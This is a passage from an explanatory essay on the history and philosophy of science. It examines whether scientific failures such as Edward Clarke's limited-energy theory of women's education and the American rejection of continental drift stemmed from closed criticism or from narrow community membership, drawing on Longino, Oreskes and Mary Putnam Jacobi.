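# Historical failures of scientific communities blamed on closed criticism and narrow membership

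## How criticism within a scientific community is meant to catch errors

Historians and philosophers of science often blame a scientific community's mistakes on how the community ran itself. Sometimes they blame closed criticism, where nobody voiced objections to the shared view, journals would not print them, or the people who held the view never answered them. In other cases they blame narrow membership, where members had so much in common, such as their background, interests, training or funder, that some of their assumptions went unquestioned.

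Writers usually cite cases from very different fields, including the limited-energy theory, which Edward Clarke used to argue against higher education for women; American geologists' refusal to accept continental drift; eugenics; social psychology before researchers repeated many of its experiments and got different results; and the Cold War strategists who planned for nuclear war. Some critics of research into catastrophic risks from AI now cite eugenics against that field.

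Both diagnoses presuppose an account of how criticism keeps a science reliable when things go well.

### Why the community matters more than the method

Scientists need judgment as well as a method to interpret an experiment. Many people learn at school that science is reliable because scientists form a hypothesis, work out what it predicts and check the prediction. But as the physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out, when an experiment goes against a theory, the theory may be wrong, or the fault may lie in the instrument, the calibration or some assumption that nobody thought to list. The result doesn't show which of these is wrong, and prejudice can influence the scientist's judgment about which to give up.

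In *Why Trust Science?*, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes (2019) argued that there is no single scientific method, and that scientific claims earn trust through the social process by which scientists vet them. In *Why Should We Trust Science?*, an extract from the book, she counts formal peer review, comments at conferences, tenure decisions, and the continuing scrutiny of published claims as other researchers try to build on them as vetting. She thinks trust also depends on scientists studying the world over a long period, so vetting is not enough on its own.

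In an interview with Paul Rosenberg (2019), also titled *Why Trust Science?*, Oreskes said that scientists can have ordinary prejudices, provided they meet in groups whose purpose is to examine claims critically, because a colleague can then point out evidence that someone has ignored. This works only if the colleague is not inclined to ignore the same evidence, so she thinks a more diverse group is more likely to catch errors.

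The general idea is much older. In *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry first published in 2002 and last revised in 2025, the philosopher Helen Longino recounts John Stuart Mill's view that people need free discussion because their faculties are fallible, and that discussion improves true beliefs as well as exposing false ones. Karl Popper saw criticism more narrowly, as a way to eliminate false theories. Longino also notes that checking is patchy in practice, since researchers repeat only some experiments and take many results on trust.

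### Longino's four conditions

Longino's own account is one of the main sources for Oreskes's. It starts from a gap between data and hypotheses, which Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, described in 1996. A researcher may have data that show a correlation and a hypothesis that asserts a cause. To get from one to the other she has to assume something about how the world works, and on a different assumption the same data would support a different hypothesis. If everyone in the field makes the same assumption, it can become invisible, and more data interpreted in the same way will not bring it to light. Longino's remedy is criticism from people with other points of view. She set four conditions that a community has to meet before its agreement qualifies as knowledge:

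1. Venues. There must be publicly recognised forums where people can criticise evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning. The condition fails when a drug company withholds its results, since outsiders cannot criticise what they have not seen.
2. Uptake. The community must do more than tolerate dissent: its beliefs have to change over time in response to criticism. The condition fails when a result persists in the literature after later work has contradicted it, a pattern that John Ioannidis and his collaborators have documented.
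3. Shared standards. Critics and those they criticise must be able to appeal to public standards, which are themselves open to criticism. The condition fails when feminist economists object that mainstream economics pursues too narrow a set of goals and the mainstream, recognising only those goals, dismisses the objection as irrelevant.
4. Tempered equality of intellectual authority. Agreement must not come from political or economic power, or from shutting out dissenting perspectives. The condition fails when reviewers judge a paper by its author's nationality or prestige, and reviews of the research on peer review have found both biases.

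Longino uses the word "tempered" because she does not want a novice to have equal authority with a specialist on every matter. She adds in her encyclopedia entry that critics can lose their standing if they fail to engage or to respond to criticism themselves.

Read literally, the 1996 wording of the uptake condition seems to require a community to change its beliefs whenever critics persist, even when the critics are wrong. Lee and Schunn interpret the condition more broadly, counting new data, reasons and arguments as uptake along with changes of belief. Under this more workable reading, geologists who answer a flat-earther with measurements have taken up his criticism, even though they still believe the Earth is round.

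The condition on standards has its own problem, because a community could use its standards to rule out the criticism it most needs. In *What counts as relevant criticism?*, Teemu Lari (2024) uses the feminist economists as his example. He argues that critics who object to a community's goals can appeal to more general goals of science, which the community does not get to set for itself.

The philosopher Boaz Miller argues in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, a 2024 book with the same title as the encyclopedia entry, that a community can satisfy all four of Longino's conditions and still go wrong. The conditions don't guarantee that anyone will think of the decisive objection or the better theory, and scientists have gained some knowledge without following Longino's procedures. Karyn Freedman (2009) argues in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity* that Longino's objectivity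 amounts to agreement about local standards, so Longino's reason for wanting diverse investigators is political. If Miller is right, the conditions can at most improve a community's odds of being right, and a community that broke one of them and made a mistake may have made it for another reason.

### Oreskes on when to trust a consensus

Oreskes applies these ideas to help people outside a field judge its claims. A layperson cannot check the evidence for most scientific claims, and even a scientist can check very little of it, so Oreskes treats expert consensus as a stand-in for knowledge. To judge whether a consensus is good enough for this, she proposes five questions about the community behind it, which Miller reproduces. Do its members bring different theoretical commitments, methodological preferences and values? Have they used different methods and considered different lines of evidence?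 Have dissenters had ample opportunity to make their case? Is the community open to new information and able to criticise itself? Is it demographically diverse? A community can meet these criteria to varying degrees, and Jacob Ossar (2022) notes in his review of *Why Trust Science?* that trust comes in degrees too. A consensus deserves less trust the further the community falls short of the criteria.

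She then has to explain the occasions on which scientists got things badly wrong. Davis Kuykendall (2022), in his review *Naomi Oreskes, Why trust science?*, lists the five that she examines:

- Clarke's limited-energy theory
- the American rejection of continental drift
- eugenics
- the supposed lack of evidence that hormonal birth control can cause depression
- recent reports that flossing does nothing for oral health

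Oreskes claims that all five showed red flags at the time, such as dissenting experts, thin evidence or data that nobody had considered. Clarke's theory, for example, rested on a study of seven women. Oreskes also holds that the bad cases usually involved informed dissent and therefore no real consensus. Ossar doubts that a non-expert could have found the red flags in time.

That last move preserves the link between consensus and truth, but if informed dissent means that there was no consensus, these cases cannot show what happens when a genuine consensus fails. They also become harder to use as evidence of closed criticism. Oreskes told Rosenberg that scientists argued about eugenics in *Science* and *Nature*, and critics who publish there have a venue.

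Oreskes blames most of the failures on an excessive attachment to one idea of proper method, rather than on closed criticism or narrow membership. She called this "methodological fetishism" in the 2016 Princeton lectures behind her book, where she argued that scientists had ignored or discounted evidence in every case, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Oreskes discusses trust in scientific findings* (2016). Flossing is the plainest example. Researchers cannot run a double-blind trial of it, because people know whether they are flossing. Anyone who accepts only double-blind trials will therefore find little evidence that it works, whatever dentists see in their patients' mouths. Even a very diverse and argumentative committee could make that mistake if all its members had learned the same rule about evidence.

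### Telling closed criticism from narrow membership

Closed criticism and narrow membership often occur together, and people who write about scientific failure tend not to distinguish them. An example adapted from Miller shows the difference. Suppose scientists agree that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and that their studies are of several types, all funded by tobacco companies. Suppose they also argue fiercely, publish their objections and answer one another in print. Their criticism is open, but their membership is narrow, so an objection that would embarrass the sponsors may never occur to anyone, or may strike everyone as not worth a grant application. Miller thinks there would still be a good chance that the conclusion was false. Kuykendall, using nearly the same example, would treat the claim as suspicious until scientists without tobacco money had corroborated it.

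A panel on passive smoking might have both public and private funding and include smokers and non-smokers, men and women, from a dozen countries. Its members might disagree about the risk but decide, before they report, to keep the disagreement to themselves to protect their reputations and the public's trust in science. John Beatty has described expert groups that hide their differences for these reasons. Such a panel would have a broad membership, but its criticism would be closed, at least to outsiders.

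Closed criticism and narrow membership need different remedies. Opening a journal to dissenters achieves little if no one in the field has thought of the objection, and recruiting outsiders achieves little if they then keep quiet. The two faults should also leave different evidence for historians. Closed criticism should leave rejected manuscripts, unanswered letters, and doubts that people wrote in diaries but didn't publish. Where membership is narrow, the archive may contain no objection at all until a newcomer makes one.

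One fault can contribute to the other, since like-minded people may find it easy to deny an outsider a hearing. Longino's equality condition partly addresses both, because it forbids a community to exclude dissenting perspectives and requires it to include the relevant ones. As Rolin (2021) notes, Longino asks for a diversity of perspectives in addition to her four norms, which suggests that she did not expect open procedures to be enough on their own.

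### What it takes to blame either one

Many scientific communities are narrow, and some of them are still right, so a historian who attributes a failure to closed criticism or narrow membership has to show more than that the community had that feature at the time. The historian also has to show that the feature kept out a specific objection or body of evidence, and that the community would otherwise have corrected its error sooner. Popular accounts of scientific failure often establish only that the feature was present.

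Even that can be hard to establish, because a community that stops answering a critic may have closed itself off or may have answered him adequately ten years earlier. Tobacco companies paid for decades of research and advocacy that denied the harms of smoking, and the scientists who eventually lost patience with it were not being closed-minded. Miller reports the worry that outsiders cannot easily tell stubborn dissenters from those with genuine concerns. A lack of dissent can also be hard to interpret. Unanimity is so rare in science that Finnur Dellsén treats it as some reason for suspicion, since one would expect a few people to hold out even against strong evidence.

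Miller also discusses a recent official inquiry that shows how easily this reasoning goes wrong. In early 2020 the experts advising the British government agreed that lockdowns would be ineffective and impractical in the UK. Two House of Commons committees concluded in 2021 that this consensus between advisers and government indicated "a degree of groupthink", the psychologist Irving Janis's term for a desire for agreement so strong that it keeps people from looking realistically at the alternatives. The consensus is weak evidence that the advisers had closed themselves to criticism, because advisers who had heard and weighed every objection might also have agreed. The committees had a stronger case about what the advisers had neglected, because they could name specific measures that other countries were using: earlier lockdowns, border controls, and effective testing and tracing. Whether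 more open-minded advisers would have changed course sooner depends on how much anyone knew about those measures in the weeks when it mattered.

Knowing which evidence was neglected does not show why it was neglected, however. In the case of the contraceptive pill, the evidence was reports from women who said that it had made them depressed. Oreskes told Jill Radsken (2019), in *Defending science in a post-fact era*, that doctors have not taken women's complaints seriously partly because medicine has a habit of dismissing what patients report about themselves. One could also blame a profession with too few women in it. But a rule that self-reports do not count as hard data would have excluded the same evidence even from a profession with many women. Knowing whether female doctors treated the reports any differently would help to choose between these explanations.

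The claim about timing is the hardest to support because it concerns something that did not happen. The best evidence is usually a comparison with another community that had the same data but lacked the feature, or with the same community after it changed. Without a comparison, reasonable people can disagree about the same history. For example, medical researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause peptic ulcers and blamed stomach acid until a new staining method showed the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. One reading is that everybody was waiting for the stain, so a better-run profession would have waited as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another reading, by the philosopher Kevin Zollman: if the acid hypothesis had spread more slowly, the bacterial one might have survived long enough for someone to find better support for it. On his reading, the researchers communicated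 too much and settled too early, which is a fault in how the community was connected but not a case of closed criticism or narrow membership.

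## The limited-energy theory and the exclusion of women from medicine

Edward Clarke argued in *Sex in Education* (1873) that girls were ruining their health by studying the way boys did. Clarke, a Boston physician, had been a professor of materia medica, the study of drugs, at Harvard. According to *The Troubled Mind in Medicine and Society*, a set of teaching materials from the National Library of Medicine, he fiercely opposed admitting women to Harvard's medical school. His book is an obvious candidate for both explanations, closed criticism and narrow membership, because a profession made up almost entirely of men was judging what women's bodies could withstand. Within a few years, a woman physician replied with data she had collected herself, so it is possible to check what the profession could have known at the time.

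### Clarke's argument

Clarke started from the idea that the body has a limited store of energy and cannot do two demanding jobs well at once. He held that a teenage girl's body has a job that a boy's does not, because her reproductive organs are developing and her periods are becoming regular. He quoted a London physician named West, who advised precautions at every period until regular menstruation was established, and who thought that a girl who did not establish it in the first few years probably never would. Clarke reasoned that because the brain uses energy for study, a girl who studies straight through her periods takes that energy from her ovaries, and the damage may be permanent. He claimed to have seen women who left school or college as excellent scholars "but with undeveloped ovaries", and who were sterile when they later married.

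His remedy was regular rest, roughly one week in four. He wrote that women's organs were a source of strength when properly cared for, and he did not consider them a defect. He even believed that if women stopped work during their periods, the quality of their work would rise to the level of men's, which helps explain his subtitle, *A Fair Chance for Girls*.

A physician named Hutchins stated the limited-energy theory more plainly in an 1875 prize essay. He wrote that a woman has as much nervous force as a man but has to spread it over more organs, so each organ gets less and fails sooner.

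The limited-energy theory drew its authority from the conservation of energy, which physicists had worked out a generation earlier. Under that law, the total energy of an isolated system stays constant. A schoolgirl is not an isolated system, because she takes in energy as food and can eat more if studying uses more. Even if her food were fixed, the law would not determine which part of her body went short, and it gives no reason why study should deprive a girl's ovaries of energy without affecting a boy's growth. Clarke needed physiological evidence for that claim.

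Clarke offered seven case histories from medical practice as evidence. Doctors mostly see people who are ill, so a doctor who treats students will meet sick students whether or not study makes anyone sick. To show that study caused illness, Clarke would have had to compare the rate of illness among girls who studied with the rate among similar girls who did not. The cases of sterile graduates have the same weakness. A woman whose ovaries never developed might have been born with the condition, and might have been sterile even if she had never studied.

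### The women who already worked through their periods

Mary Putnam Jacobi, the physician who replied to Clarke, reports in *The Question of Rest for Women During Menstruation* (1877) that he meant his proposal to cover industrial and professional work as well as school. Later critics often say that he said nothing about women who did hard physical work, which is probably too strong. But working women were the obvious test of his theory, and it was Jacobi who used the census to count them.

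In 1870 about 1.6 million American women and girls over ten, or one in six, had paid occupations. More than 867,000 of them were in domestic service. Almost none could take a week off every month, so Jacobi wrote that if Clarke was right, industry would have to change as radically as it had under the English factory laws. She thought he could be right. People had lived with foul air and bad water for centuries before anyone showed that they were deadly, and working during menstruation might also turn out to be harmful. She therefore wanted the kind of evidence that exists for the need to sleep, where people suffer in proportion to the sleep they lose.

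Jacobi too left out some women, removing nearly 374,000 agricultural labourers from her count on the grounds that most were probably Black women in the South, who "for our purposes may be excluded". She gave no further reason. These women did some of the heaviest work in the country and would have been among the best evidence against Clarke.

### How doctors used the theory against women doctors

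The belief that menstruation disables women also helped keep them out of medicine. Jacobi quotes Storer, who wrote in a book on criminal abortion that even an able and well-educated woman was unfit for "any responsible effort of mind" during her period, and that patients' lives would not be safe in her hands. In 1874 another physician, Tilt, congratulated the Obstetrical Society of London on deciding almost unanimously not to admit women, partly because he thought they could not handle the strain of midwifery while menstruating. Jacobi noted that the same volume of the *British Medical Journal* carried an editorial calling for better-trained midwives.

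Doctors kept women out of medicine because of a belief about women's bodies, and so kept out the colleagues with the most reason to question that belief. Jacobi wrote that people are quick to discover limits in human nature when the limits apply to a race, class or sex other than their own. Medical writers had studied at length how men's sexual organs influence the rest of the body, but had rarely concluded that this influence limited what men could do. Jacobi's observation is close to Oreskes's point that a colleague can correct a prejudice only if she does not share it.

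There were few women doctors, and Jacobi put the number in the 1870 census at between five and six hundred. But they had begun to build their own institutions, and Jacobi held the same chair at the Woman's Medical College in New York that Clarke had held at Harvard.

### Jacobi's survey

After Clarke's book appeared, Harvard's medical school set a Boylston Prize question on whether women need mental and bodily rest during menstruation. The entries were anonymous. Jacobi won the 1876 prize and published her essay the following year.

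She began by surveying women with 16 questions on schooling, daily exercise, family health, occupation, pain, rest and how far they could walk. She prepared a thousand copies and received 268 answers. Of the respondents, 94 (35%) said they had never had pain, discomfort or weakness during their periods, 46 had only slight or occasional trouble, and 128 (47%) had serious pain.

If Clarke was right, the women with the most education should have suffered most. Jacobi's tables lean the other way:

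| | Women with no pain | Women with pain |
|---|---|---|
| Studied Latin and higher mathematics | 55% | 43% |
| Took two or more hours of exercise a day in their school years | 57% | 47% |
| Came from a healthy family or had a healthy childhood | 64% | 38% |

Women who had continued studying into their twenties were also about twice as common in the group without pain. Women with neither a husband nor an occupation made up 8% of that group, but 32% of the women whose pain had begun some years after their first period.

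These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The education figures compare about 76 women with about 160, and a gap of 12 percentage points between groups of that size could well be due to chance. The gap in family health is much harder to explain by chance, and it suggests that constitution mattered more than schooling. Poor health might also be the cause rather than the result, since a girl who is often ill may leave school early or exercise less. The sample was also far from typical. Most respondents were well educated, because Jacobi had trouble reaching working-class women except when they came to a doctor already sick.

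Still, Clarke's theory required a large effect in the opposite direction, and there is no sign of one. The objection that sick girls left school only partly helps his case, because he had claimed that study harmed girls who graduated as excellent scholars.

Harvard had asked about rest, and Jacobi could not fully answer that question from her survey. Only nine of the women without pain habitually rested, so rest was clearly not what kept most of them well. But the women who did rest had usually started because they were in pain, and Jacobi admitted that her tables could not show whether resting from an early age would have prevented the pain.

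### Her measurements

Jacobi then looked for physical signs that menstruation weakened the body. A French experimenter, Rabuteau, had reported that pulse, temperature and urea fell during a woman's period. Doctors took urea, a waste product of protein breakdown, as a measure of how actively the body was nourishing itself. Rabuteau had studied one woman, who was living quietly in a hospital.

Jacobi and her colleagues followed six women for one to three months. They collected all the urine each woman passed in a day, measured the urea in it, and took her pulse and temperature. They also measured the grip strength of five of the women and had the sixth lift weights.

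Urea was usually above its mid-cycle level in the days before a period, and it fell after the period in ten of the twelve cycles for which she had figures. Temperature followed a similar course. It usually dropped during the period, always by less than half a degree Fahrenheit, and in most cases it stayed at or above the woman's ordinary level. The pulse was slower in some women and faster in others.

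The strength tests bear most directly on whether women can work. In 15 comparisons with the days just before their periods, the women were weaker during their periods in seven, stronger in seven and the same in one. Jacobi also reported the result that suited her least. In weightlifting, which she considered the most reliable test, the woman tested was slightly weaker during her period every time, though the largest drop was from 275 pounds to 264.

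She also recorded the pulses of eight women with a sphygmograph, an instrument that draws each beat as a curve. In most of them, arterial pressure seemed to rise in the week or so before a period and fall during it. She concluded that a woman's body stores extra nourishment each month as if for a pregnancy, and that a period disposes of this surplus, using only what the body has already set aside.

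As Jacobi pointed out, this revived an older idea. From Hippocrates until about 1845, nearly all medical writers took menstruation as proof that women had more nutritive force than they needed. Then physiologists linked it to the release of the egg, and doctors began to treat its regular return as a recurring illness. Doctors had read the same bleeding first as a sign of plenty and then as a sign of exhaustion, which illustrates the gap Longino describes between data and hypothesis.

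Jacobi's own theory went well beyond her evidence, which consisted of small differences in noisy measurements from only six women, all of them students. But her conclusion about rest did not depend on the theory. She found nothing in menstruation that made rest necessary, or even desirable, for a healthy and well-nourished woman, though she recommended that employers let women in pain rest whenever possible.

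Although she came from outside the profession's usual membership and brought new evidence, she had trained in the same medicine and kept many of its assumptions. She believed that the demands of reproduction made women more prone than men to hysteria and anaemia, that remaining unmarried too long was bad for them, and that too much mental work could upset an adolescent's nutrition. She also thought women worked best with frequent short breaks throughout the month.

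### What anonymity did for her

The prize gave a critic from an excluded group a hearing at the institution that excluded her. The judges could not hold the author's sex against the essay. In this one competition, Harvard came close to meeting Longino's condition that a community should not let an author's standing decide whether it accepts an argument.

But anonymity protected her only while the judges were reading. It gave her no post at Harvard, no students there and no say in what the school taught, and it did not oblige anyone who disagreed with her to reply. She also needed resources to enter, and few women who doubted Clarke had any of them. She had a medical degree from Paris, a professorship, colleagues at the New York Infirmary who carried out many of the urea analyses, and a family firm, G. P. Putnam's Sons, to publish the result.

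### Whether anyone listened

The National Library of Medicine asks students why Jacobi's work "was ignored" while people went on reading Clarke's. Houghton, Mifflin issued a new printing of Clarke's book in 1884, seven years after Jacobi's essay came out, which supports the claim that people kept reading him. But "ignored" is an overstatement, because a reviewer in *Popular Science Monthly* objected that Jacobi's figures were too few, and she answered him in print. The objection was fair, but anyone who made it should have objected more strongly to Clarke's theory, which rested on seven patients.

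In 1885 the Association of Collegiate Alumnae, a society of women graduates, published a survey of graduates' health in which most respondents reported good health. This tested Clarke's prediction more directly than Jacobi's survey had, because all the women had been through college. But it also had a limitation, since it left out women whose health had failed before they could graduate.

In *Functional Periodicity* (1914), the psychologist Leta Hollingworth tested what women could do instead of asking how they felt. She repeatedly tested the same women's movement and mental speed over weeks or months, and tested some men for comparison. If Storer had been right about women's minds, the women's scores should have dropped every month, but Hollingworth found no regular drop.

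When Helen Keller entered Radcliffe College in 1900, many doctors and educators still thought that too much education would harm women's development and their ability to be mothers, according to the Disability History Museum's introduction to *Sex in Education*. Harvard Medical School did not admit women until 1945.

It is harder to say how much of this Clarke caused. Harvard had turned away a woman applicant, Harriot Hunt, in 1850, more than twenty years before his book, so the theory cannot have started the exclusion. It gave people who already favoured exclusion a medical reason for it. It also did not stop women from going to college. The American women's colleges Smith and Wellesley both opened in 1875, at the height of the argument over the book.

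### Was there ever a consensus?

Many physicians believed that menstruation weakened women, a looser claim than Clarke's, but Jacobi's survey of the literature shows wide disagreement even about that. King, a doctor in Washington, thought that menstruation was itself a disease and wanted girls to marry at puberty and have one pregnancy after another, which is hard to reconcile with Clarke's advice to protect their development. Hirt, a German writer on industrial health, called menstruation a condition bordering on illness, yet concluded that factories needed no special rules for it. In *Sex in Industry*, Ames quoted Hirt's opening page and left readers with an impression that Hirt's conclusions did not support. Hérard flatly denied that women caught diseases more easily during their periods.

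Harvard would hardly have offered a prize on a question everyone regarded as settled, or given it to an essay that contradicted a consensus. Clarke's theory was popular and had prominent supporters, but there is no good evidence that nearly all the relevant experts ever agreed on it. This fits Oreskes's view that such failures usually involved no real consensus.

### Closed criticism or narrow membership?

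Closed criticism does not explain the early part of this story well, because objections were easy to find. In 1874, a year after Clarke's book appeared, Julia Ward Howe edited a volume of replies to it, and Jacobi's rebuttal then won a prize from Clarke's own university. If the community was closed to criticism, it was in the sense that Clarke's supporters kept repeating the theory without answering the evidence against it. The belief's long life suggests that they did, but a reprint shows only that people were buying the book. A proper test would trace how medical textbooks and teachers treated Jacobi's results after 1877.

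Narrow membership is a more plausible explanation than closed criticism. Women made the best case against Clarke. As a woman physician, Jacobi thought to ask why men's bodies never seemed to limit them, and she knew women who would help her gather answers. The closest thing to a comparison group is the small community of women doctors in New York, who had access to the same medical literature as the men at Harvard but came to a different conclusion.

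Jacobi had a stake in the answer, just as Clarke did, which complicates the comparison. To her credit, she published the finding that nearly half of her respondents had serious pain, which her opponents could easily have used. Men could also have collected such evidence, and at least one had started to. Jacobi cites an earlier survey by a Frenchman, Brierre de Boismont, who had questioned 360 women and found that 23% were free of pain. A profession with more women would probably have collected the evidence sooner and on a larger scale. Modern studies of who researches women's health can test this claim on many more cases.

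It is unclear whether admitting women would also have led the profession to drop the theory sooner. Jacobi's evidence was in print by 1877, yet doctors were still repeating the belief in 1900. Many of them had an interest in defending the theory because it justified keeping women out of their profession, and they might have ignored a dozen critics like Jacobi as easily as one. Admitting women would have helped most by changing who taught medicine and who decided what counted as an answer, which is a larger change than letting a critic enter a competition.

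## Continental drift and American standards of good method

From the 1920s until the 1960s, most American geologists dismissed continental drift, the idea that continents move sideways over the Earth's surface, even though they prided themselves on considering rival explanations. The doctors who accepted Clarke's claims had an interest in keeping women out of their profession, but American geologists had no comparable interest in believing that continents stay where they are. Oreskes (1999), in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, concluded from archives on three continents that the geologists rejected drift because it seemed to conflict with their standards for good geological work.

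### What Wegener had to go on

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass, which he later named Pangaea, and had since drifted apart. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, traces the idea back to the geographer Abraham Ortelius, who wrote in 1596 that earthquakes and flood had torn America away from Europe and Africa. But Wegener argued for it at length and from several kinds of evidence. The coasts of South America and Africa fit together. Very similar fossil plants and animals are found on continents now separated by oceans. Mountain belts on one side of the Atlantic seem to continue on the other. And some regions that are now temperate contain fossils and deposits typical of cold places, as if the land had moved from one climate zone to another.

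The proposal of continental drift came when geologists were losing their main explanation of how mountains formed. For most of the nineteenth century, they had thought that the Earth was cooling and shrinking, which wrinkled its surface. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess compared the Earth to a drying apple. He believed that old continents collapsed to become ocean floor and old ocean floor became dry land, so animals could once have walked from Africa to India over land that has since sunk. In the United States, James Dwight Dana had a different version of the theory, in which continents and oceans formed early and stayed in place.

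Oreskes's short history *Continental Drift* lists three findings that refuted contraction theory. Geologists who mapped the Alps and the Appalachians found that folding had shortened the rock layers by hundreds of miles, far more than cooling could explain. Physicists found that radioactive elements produce heat inside the Earth, so scientists could no longer assume that it had simply been cooling. And scientists who measured gravity found that the extra mass of a mountain is balanced by a shortage of mass underneath it. This meant the land floats on denser material, a condition called isostasy, and a floating continent cannot sink to become ocean floor.

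The fossils therefore seemed to require a land connection that isostasy did not allow. Wegener resolved the contradiction by proposing that the continents had once been joined directly and had then moved apart.

Wegener also wrongly thought that Greenland had separated from Europe very recently, so he expected it to be moving away by metres a year, which surveyors should have been able to detect. Plates move at 3 to 10 centimetres a year, too slowly for anyone to measure at the time.

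### Whether drift lacked a cause

According to Oreskes, scientists in several countries argued about the possible causes of continental drift throughout the 1920s. She says textbooks are therefore wrong to claim, as they often do, that geologists rejected drift because nobody could explain what moved the continents.

Wegener himself suggested that the continents were moved by tidal forces and by a weak force, due to the Earth's rotation, that pushes them away from the poles. Fano and Macchia recount in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties* that the English geophysicist Harold Jeffreys easily showed that such forces were much too small. In 1924 Jeffreys also argued from earthquake waves that the mantle, the thick layer under the crust, was too stiff to let continents move.

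Others offered better explanations of how continents could move. Reginald Daly, a Harvard professor and the strongest American defender of drift, thought that sediment piling up at a continent's edge could unbalance the continent until it broke, and that one part would then slide downhill over a glassy layer beneath. The Irish geologist John Joly suggested that radioactive heat builds up until the layer under the continents melts, and that even weak forces can move the continents while that layer is molten.

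The British geologist Arthur Holmes came closest to the modern view. He argued that radioactive heat sets up convection currents in the mantle. Where a current rises and spreads out, it splits a continent and carries the pieces apart, and where currents sink, they crumple the land above. To answer the objection about stiffness, Holmes suggested that rock that is rigid during an earthquake might still flow under a stress that lasts for millions of years. Scandinavia gave this some support. It has been rising since the ice sheet that weighed it down melted, so something underneath must be able to flow.

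According to Oreskes, many geologists thought Holmes had found the cause of drift, but American opposition did not soften. This is good evidence that the lack of a mechanism was not the only reason for the opposition. It may still have mattered, because Holmes had no direct evidence of the currents he proposed. The philosophers Weber and Šešelja consider his model tentative and too poorly supported to have justified accepting drift (*In Defence of Rationalist Accounts of the Continental Drift Debate*, 2020).

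### Three standards that counted against drift

Oreskes gives three reasons for the American hostility, and each began as a sensible rule or a useful result.

Many American geologists followed what T. C. Chamberlin, of the University of Chicago, had called the method of multiple working hypotheses. A geologist was supposed to start from observations, think of several explanations and weigh the evidence for each. Americans associated this method with good government, believing that science, like a free society, should be pluralistic and should not defer to authority. Wegener seemed to have chosen one grand theory first and then looked for evidence, so they considered his work autocratic as well as unsound.

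The same rule could have helped Wegener, since a geologist who wants to consider several hypotheses should include drift, regardless of how he arrived at it. His critics judged his conduct by the rule without considering whether they were following it themselves.

It is also uncertain how much the rule influenced anyone. Fano and Macchia cite the philosopher Ronald Giere, who gives the example of Chamberlin's son Rollin, another Chicago geologist. Rollin listed eighteen objections to Wegener in 1926. In Giere's view, he cared much more about defending his father's theory of how the Earth formed than about following his father's method. The complaint also appeared in Britain, where Philip Lake wrote in the *Geological Magazine* in 1922 that Wegener "is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause". INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift*, a collection of early reactions, includes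 the remark.

The second reason was a particular version of isostasy. In a simple model, the crust consists of tall blocks standing side by side. John Henry Pratt had proposed that all the blocks reach down to the same depth and weigh the same, so a taller block must be made of less dense rock. If the blocks reach 100 kilometres below sea level, one that stands 5 kilometres above it must be about 5% less dense than one that stops at sea level. George Biddell Airy had proposed instead that the blocks are equally dense and that taller ones reach deeper, as big icebergs do.

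Two American geodesists, John Hayford and William Bowie, adopted Pratt's assumption of a uniform depth and used it to predict the effects of isostasy across the United States very precisely. Colleagues first took this as proof of isostasy in general, but later as proof of Pratt's version. Drift did not fit that version, because moving continents would squeeze the crust and make it thicker in some places than in others. Pratt's convenient assumption had worked so well for so long that the Americans no longer treated it as an assumption, and they kept his version and gave up drift. But as Fano and Macchia point out, Pratt's success with the American data did not show that Airy's model would fail with the same data.

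The third reason was uniformitarianism, the principle that geologists should use the present to interpret the past. Many believed that it had made geology a science, since without it they could not rule out a biblical creation. Historical geologists relied on it every time they inferred an ancient climate from the fossils of animals in a rock. But if the continents had once been arranged differently, ocean currents and climates would have been different too, and land in the tropics might not have had tropical animals. Drift therefore threatened an inference that these geologists made routinely.

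In 1965 Stephen Jay Gould separated two claims that the principle of uniformitarianism had combined. The first is that the laws of nature do not change, which every science must assume. The second is that conditions on Earth have always been much as they are now, and continental drift contradicts only this claim. Fano and Macchia think that geologists who rejected drift used the good standing of the first claim to defend the second.

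### The land bridges

The fossils remained a problem for anyone who thought that the continents had never moved. In articles that Oreskes dates to 1933, Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis, two leading American geologists, proposed that narrow strips of land, like the isthmus of Panama, had joined the continents from time to time. They thought that mountain-building forces had raised these strips, which had later sunk.

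Oreskes calls the proposed land bridges patently ad hoc, because the only evidence for them was the fossils they were supposed to explain. They did not explain why the rocks match across the Atlantic. They also revived Wegener's earlier objection that a bridge made of light continental rock should not sink into the denser ocean floor. American geologists still widely accepted the proposal. *Our Wandering Continents*, a thorough survey of the evidence for drift published by the South African geologist Alexander du Toit in 1937, had little effect in North America.

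On the generous reading of Longino's uptake condition, a community can respond to critics by giving reasons. Schuchert and Willis met this condition because they took the fossil evidence seriously enough to produce an alternative explanation. But the condition cannot distinguish a good answer from a convenient one, which was the distinction that mattered in this case.

### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

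Geologists may have been right not to accept drift in 1930. Weber and Šešelja distinguish accepting a theory, which makes it part of established knowledge, from pursuing it, which means finding it promising enough to work on. They think Wegener's theory deserved pursuit but not acceptance, because it faced serious theoretical objections and was implausible given the physics of the day. They add that geologists never accepted Wegener's version, in which forces that are far too weak push the continents through the ocean floor. In the version geologists accepted in the 1960s, the continents do not plough through the ocean floor.

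Fano and Macchia go further and argue that rejecting drift in the 1930s was irrational. They use Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. First they put the initial probability of drift at 5%, which allows for geologists' dislike of speculation. Then they estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be if drift were true and if it were false:

| Evidence | Probability if continents drift | Probability if they do not |
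|---|---|---|
| Past climates | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fossils | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Matching rocks | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fit of the coasts | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| No direct sign of movement | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Success of Pratt's isostasy | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Dividing the first number by the second in each row and multiplying the six results gives 81. The starting odds were 1 to 19 in favor of drift, so the final odds are 81 to 19, a probability of 81%.

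Fano and Macchia say that small changes in the initial estimates make little difference, but some fairly modest changes do. If the initial probability is 1% instead of 5%, the result falls to 45%. It falls to 46% if a geologist trusted the land bridges enough to assign the fossils a probability of 0.5 without drift. The calculation also treats the climate and fossil evidence as independent, although geologists inferred many past climates from fossils. A reasonable person could therefore have reached a result above or below 50%.

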